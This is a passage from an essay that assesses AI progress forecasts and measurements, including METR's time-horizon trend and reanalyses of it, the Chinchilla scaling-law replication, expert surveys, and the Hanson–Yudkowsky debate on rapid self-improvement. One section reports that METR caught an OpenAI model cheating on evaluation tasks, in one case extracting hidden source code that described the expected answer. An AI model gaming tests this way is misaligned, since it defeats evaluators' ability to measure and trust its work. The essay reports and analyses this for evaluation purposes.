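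METR's main objection to fitting a sigmoid is that the data do not yet show a slowdown. Before its inflection point, a sigmoid looks almost exactly like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. For example, METR's own fit put the inflection point in the distant future, while Ge and colleagues' fit put it in the recent past.

### METR's own trend also missed

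METR's seven-month doubling time also predicted badly, though critics of the plateau sometimes treat the plateau's failure as a success for METR's trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. The table projects Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon forward to the release date of Opus 4.6, using three of METR's doubling times.

| Doubling time | Models METR used | Horizon on 5 February 2026 |
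|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Frontier models, 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 models | 5.4 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | 14.8 hours |
| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The 89-day rate comes closest, but it was not a forecast, because METR calculated it in January 2026, partly from models released during the year in question, including o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The line already passes near a horizon of five hours in November 2025, so it has to be extrapolated only a short way.

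The 143-day rate is a fairer test of what people could have learned from METR's data in 2025. Kwa and colleagues reported it in their paper and noted that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain. But they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and said their confidence in the recent trend was low. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon (167 working hours) was mid-2029, based on the slower trend. They wrote that 2027 was more likely if the faster trend continued. Anyone who read past the headline result therefore knew about the faster trend, which turned out to be closer to the truth, though even 143 days was too slow. The test is imperfect because the version of the paper with these numbers includes o3, which came out after the starting date.

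Todd faced the same choice in his own forecasts, between a long, slow trend and a short, fast one, and it still makes a large difference. A one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings away from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026. AI would reach it in January 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, and in April 2028 if each takes 207.

The growth rate also depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR (2026) moved to a larger version in January, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Growth over a year therefore rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold on the first estimate, and from 10-fold to 17-fold on the second. No AI model had improved, but two versions of GPT-4 had lower horizons on the new suite and GPT-5 had a higher one, so the line between them was steeper. METR thinks the new tasks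 probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

### How much a single horizon can change

METR has found several problems in its own analysis. Until March 2026, its curve fitting penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated their horizons. Correcting it lowered recent results by up to 20%. METR (2026) then published a long check of its other assumptions, taking most of its examples from Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task suite.

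| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, the model in the second row has a better record but a lower horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. Such failures would be almost impossible under a steep logistic curve, so the fitting procedure flattens the curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and the horizon shorter.

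The third row deals with errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated them. To adjust for this, METR adds more noise to the data, measures how much the horizon rises, and extends that relationship back to zero noise. METR puts little weight on the exact result. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives another reason for doubt. Its author wrote an easy and a hard version of one task, and METR's dataset lists 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one.

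A handful of tasks account for the private-task result. Only 34 of the 228 tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on some of them, including research problems on which Opus 4.5 had scored zero. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of problem, and that a few such tasks can change the whole estimate.

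All of these alternatives fall within METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that with an interval this wide, the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical accident. He quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". But even the lowest value in the table is well above the 3.2 hours that the 207-day trend predicted. METR found that its adjustments had much less effect on earlier models, so they can't remove most of the gap. This is fairly strong evidence that growth was faster than one doubling every seven months, but weak evidence of how much faster.

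The shortage of long tasks makes this worse. Of the 31 tasks in the newer suite that take eight hours or more, METR had human timings for only five, and no task takes more than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) had earlier found a similar shortage among shorter tasks. METR's published list had 14 tasks that took one to four hours, the range the frontier was moving through in 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

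That limit can also bias later analyses. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, projects when AI will reach a horizon of a working week, month or year. Following METR's rule, it leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable numbers but removes the models that improved most, so the remaining ones will tend to show slower growth.

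#### Three values for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a time horizon, because the result depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
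|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. This difference depends entirely on how cheating is scored. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon slightly below Opus 4.6's. Someone plotting a trend would conclude from this value that progress had stalled, or from the highest that it had accelerated sharply. METR relied on other evidence instead, including OpenAI's benchmark scores, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

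### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

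They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f, that can rise steeply in some places and slowly in others:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t).

Each AI has its own ability, α, but all share the same β and curve. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A half-hour task in METR's suite is therefore not much harder for AI than a two-minute one, and a model that improves slightly can jump from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Getting from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement.

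Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on data they had not used for fitting. They divided the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks, split the families into five groups, and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their curves did better than METR's best version of the straight line on all 12 measures, including the Brier score and log loss. The improvement came mainly from models of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The methods agreed closely for the strongest models.

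Some of the rapid growth in 2024, in the middle of the chart, therefore came from models crossing the flat region, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. A doubling time that starts there may overstate how fast ability was growing. But the flat region ends at 30 minutes, so it can't explain the rise from one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability, α, in suitable units, the points almost coincided with METR's original horizons, so METR's chart may track ability well even where its horizons are inaccurate as measures of time.

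Their analysis also shows that repeated attempts at a task add less information than METR's method assumes. If attempts were independent, an AI's attempts at a given task would have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%. Running one task eight times therefore provides much less information than running eight different tasks. The analysis also gives reason for caution about longer horizons, since nobody knows whether f will be flat, steep or straight for tasks that take weeks.

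*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a quite different curve, in which an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work. Its success rate on a task of length t is then p = 2^(−t/h), which halves with each additional h. On this model the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. Kwa and colleagues measured a somewhat larger gap, of four to six times. METR tried a more general curve that includes constant risk as a special case, and it predicted held-out tasks about as well as the logistic curve. So we can't yet tell from the data which curve is right, and the choice matters a good deal to anyone who needs an AI to succeed 99% of the time.

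Another reanalysis produced an estimate far above METR's. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AI with human reliability at each task length, instead of with a fixed 50%, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. Measured this way, the author argues, the gap closes faster than exponentially. The author does not offer 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, as a serious estimate, because the human timings are too poor. But the argument suggests that a fixed success rate might understate progress, whereas most published criticisms imply that METR overstates it.

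#### Whose time counts

Refitting the data cannot fix problems in how METR collected it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial, and the people timed on them too few and too unrepresentative, for anyone to infer much about automation from the chart. METR admits the first point. A program scores all the tasks, which rules out most work whose quality is a matter of judgement, and few of the tasks involve penalties for mistakes or require cooperation.

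In a small METR test on its internal software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The AI models' results matched the contractors' times. If METR had measured all its tasks by the times of people who already knew the work, every horizon might be 5 to 18 times shorter, or two to four doublings. If that ratio were constant, the doubling time would stay the same, and so would forecasts of the growth rate. But forecasts of when AI can replace an experienced employee would move one or two years later if horizons double every six months. Kwa and colleagues also found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which again supports the estimated growth rate more than the horizon lengths.

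### The Chinchilla scaling law

METR's critics started with a public dataset. Epoch AI's best-known correction of another group's work had to start with a picture. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann published a formula for how well a language model predicts text, often called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they trained with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of tokens in its training text, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Developers can use the formula to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text, and forecasters can use it to work out how much compute a given improvement will need.

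In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI tried to replicate one of DeepMind's three methods. DeepMind had not released the data, so they reconstructed about 240 training runs from the points in a published graph. Their best fit clearly differed from the original.

| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
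| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The original confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. They would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's other two methods had given about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. The published formula implied several times as many, but the corrected one is consistent with 20. The DeepMind researchers traced the error to their fitting software, which had stopped before it reached the best answer.

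Epoch AI had itself used the original formula in a forecast. Its Direct Approach, from 2023, estimates how much training compute a model would need before its writing became very hard to tell from a person's, and treats that as a rough upper limit on the compute needed to automate intellectual work. The important quantity is L − E, the part of the error that more training can remove. Reducing it to, say, 0.05 takes at least about 10²⁸ computing operations with the original numbers. With the corrected numbers it takes about 4 × 10²⁶, which is 25 to 45 times less, depending on how one rounds the originals. If the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, the correction brings the date forward by two or three years. Other uncertain inputs affect the full forecast more, but this is still a large change to result from a program that stopped too early, and debating whether the Direct Approach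 was a good idea could not have revealed the mistake.

### Survey answers that depend on the question

AI Impacts, the project that Katja Grace ran, tested its own surveys by giving differently worded questions to randomly chosen groups of respondents. Any difference between the groups' answers, apart from chance, must then come from the wording. Its largest survey, in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. One group estimated when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their average forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The other group estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their average forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

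An occupation is made up of tasks, so the milestone for occupations should not come 69 years after the one for tasks. This gap is also larger than the changes that made the news between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. A headline saying that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 therefore depends mostly on which half of the sample the journalist used.

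A second experiment varied the form of the question. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, while others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. Asking for the chance generally produced later dates. AI Impacts combined answers to the two forms for its headline results, but kept the results for tasks and occupations separate.

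In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski examined how AI Impacts turned survey answers into headline forecasts, and published his code. Each respondent had given only three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and 50% by another. To produce a curve for the whole group, an analyst has to fit a full distribution to each person's three points and then combine thousands of distributions. AI Impacts had averaged them, but Adamczewski preferred the median. If five researchers give a 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 90% chance of full automation by some date, the average is 27% and the median is 10%, because one confident person has a large effect on an average. He also recommended combining the answers on tasks and occupations, and showing how widely respondents disagreed instead of drawing a single line.

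These are reasonable judgment calls, but combining two inconsistent answers doesn't reveal which one the respondents believe. The published data show that the surveys can't support a precise date. The surveys may be more useful for tracking change, since AI Impacts asked the same questions in several years and the wording effect should partly cancel out.

#### A percentage of what?

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported a forecast from its LEAP panel. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The rapid one included AI that outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The Institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

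A reader who writes as titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that AI will progress moderately might still expect 23% of the panel to vote for "rapid". That person would answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario almost no chance. Another person might give the same answer because they think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for "rapid". We can't tell from the average how many panel members reasoned in each way.

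Titotal found this error by comparing the exact question with the Institute's summary. Reanalysing the numbers could not have revealed it, because they were correct. The mistake was easy to make, since the question's design had a sensible purpose. No official statistic can settle scenarios this broad, and a vote of the panel at least gives an answer.

### What made the checks possible

These cases suggest what others need in order to check a dataset. The raw results matter most. Ge and colleagues could download METR's and start fitting curves, while Besiroglu's team first had to recover the data it needed from a graph. Code also matters, because a written method rarely mentions every setting, and METR's penalty on steep slopes was a small setting with an effect of up to 20%. For surveys, the equivalent of code is the exact wording of each question and a record of who saw which version.

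A version history lets people judge old forecasts fairly. METR records on its page when it added each model, corrected its curve fitting and warned about horizons above 16 hours, so anyone who scores a forecast from February 2026 can see that its author was working with uncorrected numbers. A licence determines whether others may copy and republish the data. Epoch AI releases its datasets under one that allows any use with credit, so a critic can publish a corrected version instead of only describing the correction. A stated takeaway gives critics a specific claim to test. Ge and colleagues named a date for their inflection point, so anyone could tell within months that the simple version of their idea had failed.

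The main limit of METR's open data is that outsiders can't rerun most of the tasks. They can recalculate everything from METR's record of successes and failures, but METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private. It has a good reason, since AI companies could train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean less. Outsiders have therefore checked METR's statistics thoroughly but hardly checked its measurements, and it was METR's own staff who caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating.

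AI companies' measurements of how far they have automated their own research are much harder to check. Naam argues that forecasters should now prefer these figures to benchmarks, because they come from real work. He points out that at an 80% success rate, the length of the research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Real work is closer to what people want to know about, but the tasks are confidential, so nobody outside can count the long ones, try another definition of success or fit a different curve. Those are the checks that changed the interpretation of METR's results. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released as much detail.

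An outside evaluator solves only part of the problem. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the arrangement as formal oversight. According to Newsroom America, METR published a study in November 2026 which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The published version was heavily redacted, so readers who doubt the estimate can't find out which of its assumptions matters most, or what the estimate would be if they changed it.

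## How long arguments and scenario models have fared

Outsiders could correct METR's horizons and DeepMind's scaling law by redoing a calculation. Long arguments about when AGI will arrive seldom depend on one calculation, so people usually judge them by their record, which goes back to the 1950s. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled the collection for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

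The predictions took many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year someone had given a 50% chance. If someone had given a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date. Some of this was guesswork. "Within thirty years", for example, could mean a date thirty years away or a range with its midpoint fifteen years away.

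Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. About 34% of the 62 expert predictions and 39% of the 33 non-expert ones put it 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a half-serious claim that experts expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

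The fifteen failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every dated prediction had either failed or was still open. The failures show that some people expected AI too soon, but they are not evidence about people who named later dates. Early tallies of the LEAP panel's forecasts have the opposite problem, because only forecasts that were too slow can fail early.

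The finding about experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and 62 of its entries read "expert authority", matching the number of experts in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had probably misread this column. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, had therefore counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another.

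Armstrong and Sotala had accidentally compared predictions based on unexplained expert opinion with predictions that often came with a model or an argument. The two sets of dates looked similar, but Grace thought the categories were too muddled to conclude that working out an argument makes little difference to the date people give. The second group also included non-experts who had not consulted any expert, and Kurzweil probably gave much the same forecast whether or not he mentioned hardware trends.

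Armstrong then divided the predictors into four groups by field. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* uses the same groups for a cleaned version of the data, with 65 predictions, that leaves out duplicates, survey averages, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. The table combines the two analyses.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
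|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, although the last column includes only six futurists and six people in the "others" row. The differences don't show which group is right. People may choose to work on AGI because they already think it is close, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes this bias as likely. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered a survey. People who write long reports on AGI have also volunteered their views, so the dates in such reports are probably earlier than those the field as a whole would give.

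In a follow-up, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions, including those of the Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They concluded that models had done better than expert judgement and that experts were generally overconfident. Five well-known predictions are a small and unusual sample, but the result is some evidence in favour of writing the reasoning down.

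### The dispute over sudden jumps

People who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can still disagree about how sudden its arrival will be. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued about this in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in an e-book of about 730 pages. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

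Yudkowsky argued that because AI research is intellectual work, an AI that is good enough at it can improve its own design, and the improved version will be better at making the next improvement. If each gain makes the next one easy enough, progress speeds up like a chain reaction, and one project could go from modest ability to overwhelming power in weeks or even hours. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could reach the Moon.

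Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations, which firms and countries copy and buy from each other. He thought a single project could not easily get far ahead, because it would depend on the rest of the economy for most of its knowledge. He expected the big change to come from computer emulations of human brains, which would transform labour markets quickly but across the whole economy. Much of the disagreement is about whether intelligence depends mainly on a few general insights or on a huge stock of particular knowledge.

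An economist at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but was surprised that he took the idea seriously at all. The economist objected that people learn more about the world from observation than from imagination. Both sides had little to observe, but they did draw on real history. They argued by analogy from evolution and past economic growth, which does not imply a particular test score in a particular year.

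Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano also expected enormous change, but thought it would be continuous. He argued that many people will try to build any valuable ability, so someone will sell a slightly worse version before anyone builds a very good one. He had earlier proposed a way to test this view, predicting that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so the world should have some warning before the fastest change.

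Yudkowsky objected that, with hindsight, people can always find some measure on which progress was smooth. He argued that Go-playing strength might have followed a neat line from 2014 to 2018 if someone had measured it inside DeepMind, but AlphaGo came as a shock to everyone outside. Richard Ngo, who took part in the same discussions, thought Yudkowsky relied too much on one powerful abstraction and paid too little attention to how messy such abstractions become in the real world. Ngo had the same complaint about the 2008 debate.

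### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts tried to bring data to this dispute. Grace explained the logic to Filan: if someone claims that AI will probably see a huge jump, one can check how often technologies do, and then ask whether AI differs from them in a way that makes jumps more likely. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which grew until 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measures a jump by how far ahead of schedule it came:

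jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ (past progress per year) − (years since last record).

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate, made in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was more than 100 years, and "robust" if it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that met both conditions, five of which are in this table.

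| Event | What it improved | Size of the jump, in years |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| New type of superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

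About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. These jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, but occurred in only about 0.1% of years. Based on these figures, a forecaster would start from 0.1% when estimating the chance that next year will bring a large jump in AI, but from 14% when estimating the chance that the step to human-level AI will be part of one.

All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate tally, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, counts 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. If closer checking confirmed a third of them, that would be 8% of technologies instead of 32%. Even so, Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

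Some of the examples show how both sides could be partly right. Aeroplanes became faster gradually, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they reached that range in 1919, the record jumped because it now reflected years of gradual gains in speed. Similarly, if an AI system's reliability improves a little each year until a company can leave it unsupervised, its economic effect might jump without any jump in its abilities. Grace points out that someone watching the separate trends for rockets and planes could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

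The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, or some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing along that curve, and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build one larger than the *Great Eastern*.

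AI Impacts' measure has a further weakness for AI: it can hardly register a jump in a trend that is already very fast. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. To count as even a ten-year jump, a model would have to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 working years. A hundredfold increase overnight would fall far short of that.

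The study refutes both the claim that technologies never jump and the claim that important inventions usually do. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump in the syphilis trends that AI Impacts examined. The study can't refute Yudkowsky's main argument, because none of its 38 trends was about a technology that did its own research. Christiano's supporters can fairly say that Yudkowsky is asking for an exception to the historical pattern. Whether AI deserves one depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next, which trends in cotton gins and bridges don't show.

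#### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts' other evidence does concern AI, and tests the narrower claim that AI passes quickly through the human range. Grace had already cited chess against this claim. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at 49 years. It began in 1957 with a program rated at about 800, the level of a human beginner, and ended in 2006 when a program rated 2902 passed Garry Kasparov's 2851. The early rating comes from a graph that cites no source, but the finding does not depend much on it, because even the forty years from 1957 to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 are a long time.

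AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts that time at about 38 years. AI Impacts estimates that the same crossing took more than 30 years in Go and about 20 in StarCraft, a computer strategy game, though the StarCraft figure covers only the range up to high professional level. AI took 3 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at sorting photographs into categories.

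These cases show that AI does not always pass through the human range quickly. They are less useful for predicting how long the next crossing will take, because most of the years in the table of games date from when computers were slow and few people worked on AI. The record on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. Grace's point still holds for the past, but a forecaster who applied the chess figure to mathematics in 2024 would have been wrong by decades.

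### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to name near-term events for which their theories implied different forecasts. One of the few they settled on was whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An AI reached that level in July 2025.

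Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, and both men did better than the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament, who had put the chance of AI winning gold at 2.3%. But Yudkowsky had given it only twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who trusted them equally before should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. If AI had missed gold, the same reader should have favored Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one. The reader would need five independent two-to-one results, all favoring the same forecaster, to become 95% confident in him.

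Even the two-to-one ratio applies only to their forecasts on this question, not to their theories about whether progress is smooth, because the question depended on how fast progress would be. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems had together scored one point below the gold threshold, so gold a year later was a small step. Someone who firmly believed in continuous progress but expected it to be faster could have given 50% in 2021. Christiano had also put less than 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem of the contest, and the gold-level systems that OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced in 2025 solved five of the six problems but not the hardest.

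### Biological Anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra tried to replace this kind of argument with a model. Nobody had a scale of AI ability that experts would accept, so she forecast how much computation developers could afford, which is easier to measure. Her model compares that amount with the computation that might be needed to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It treats the probability that such an AI is possible in a given future year as the probability that developers could afford more than the required computation that year.

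| Input | Cotra's central assumption | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a human brain | About 10¹⁵ operations a second | Neuroscience, uncertain by several powers of ten |
| Computation to train the AI | From about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations | Choice among biological comparisons |
| Better training methods | Requirement halves every two to three years | Past results on a few tasks, plus judgement |
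| Price of computation | Halves every two and a half years | Past prices, plus judgement |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years | Judgement about companies |

The lower end of the second row comes from a human lifetime. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. The upper end is an estimate of all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors since neurons evolved. Cotra placed estimates for a neural network about as powerful as a brain between these two. They differ mainly in how long the AI has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. She gave the neural network estimates 65% of the weight, the lifetime comparison 5%, evolution 10% and a comparison based on the size of the human genome 10%. She left the last 10% for the possibility that none of them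 was right.

The two ends of the range are 17 powers of ten apart, and no measurement could establish where in it the answer lay. The measured inputs determine how quickly developers move through the range. But the weights are an opinion about how similar AI training is to evolution or childhood, and they largely determine whether the median falls in 2035 or 2065.

Yudkowsky attacked this part of the model in December 2021, arguing that the computation a brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI will need, because the two work so differently. He compared the method to predicting that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because a brain uses that much power. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had used a similar comparison between brains and computers in 1988 to predict human-level AI around 2010. Armstrong and Sotala had raised a related objection to arguments of the form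 "Moore's law, hence AI". Such a forecast works only if AI needs no new insights, a step they found forecasters often left out.

Cotra's model partly accounts for new ideas, since it assumes that training methods improve steadily and assigns 10% to "none of the above". But if AI needs one specific discovery, steady improvement is the wrong way to represent it. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust the precise date, but it does not provide a better date, and he declined to offer a full probability distribution of his own.

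In August 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward by ten years. Most of the change came from reconsidering assumptions that anyone could have questioned in 2020, rather than from learning much about brains. She now thought that AI would be transformative once it could automate AI research, which is a lower bar than she had set before, and that it might learn to do this from fairly short tasks. She also gave some weight to progress having been faster than she had expected.

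Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive still can't be scored, but one of its inputs can be compared with later data. If the computation required for training halves every two and a half years, training methods become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Ho and colleagues estimate from benchmark data that they become about 6 times as efficient each year. Combined with Cotra's assumptions for prices and spending, the slower rate multiplies effective computation by about 2.5 a year, and the faster one by about 11. Growth of ten orders of magnitude takes 26 years at the slower rate and less than 10 at the faster one. Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, reviewed Cotra's model in 2026 and also attributed most of its error to assuming that training methods would improve too slowly.

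In 2020, Cotra had data from an OpenAI study, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to make such gains on a task as distant as transformative AI. The adjustment was reasonable, but it made her estimate less accurate. The newer estimate is also uncertain, because it varied widely between families of models.

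The report's main premise about what would drive AI progress has held up well, but its forecast date was a poor guide to how fast progress would go. Cotra assumed that developers would keep getting more capable AI by training larger neural networks with more computation. Many researchers doubted this in 2020, but companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on that basis.

### A story written in 2021

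In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' study of jumps, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario for AI starting in 2022. GPT-3 was still the best-known language model, and ChatGPT was more than a year away. He described what he thought most likely in each year and used that as the starting point for the next, without a formal model.

The story correctly predicted that models would work through problems step by step, that developers would increase the computation used to answer questions as well as to train models, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that America would restrict exports of AI chips. But Kokotajlo expected AI to match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and Meta announced a system that played at a strong human level in November 2022. He also gave AI propaganda and censorship a central role and had them split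 the internet into political territories, which has not happened to nearly that extent. Readers who later checked the story claim by claim generally thought it had held up well.

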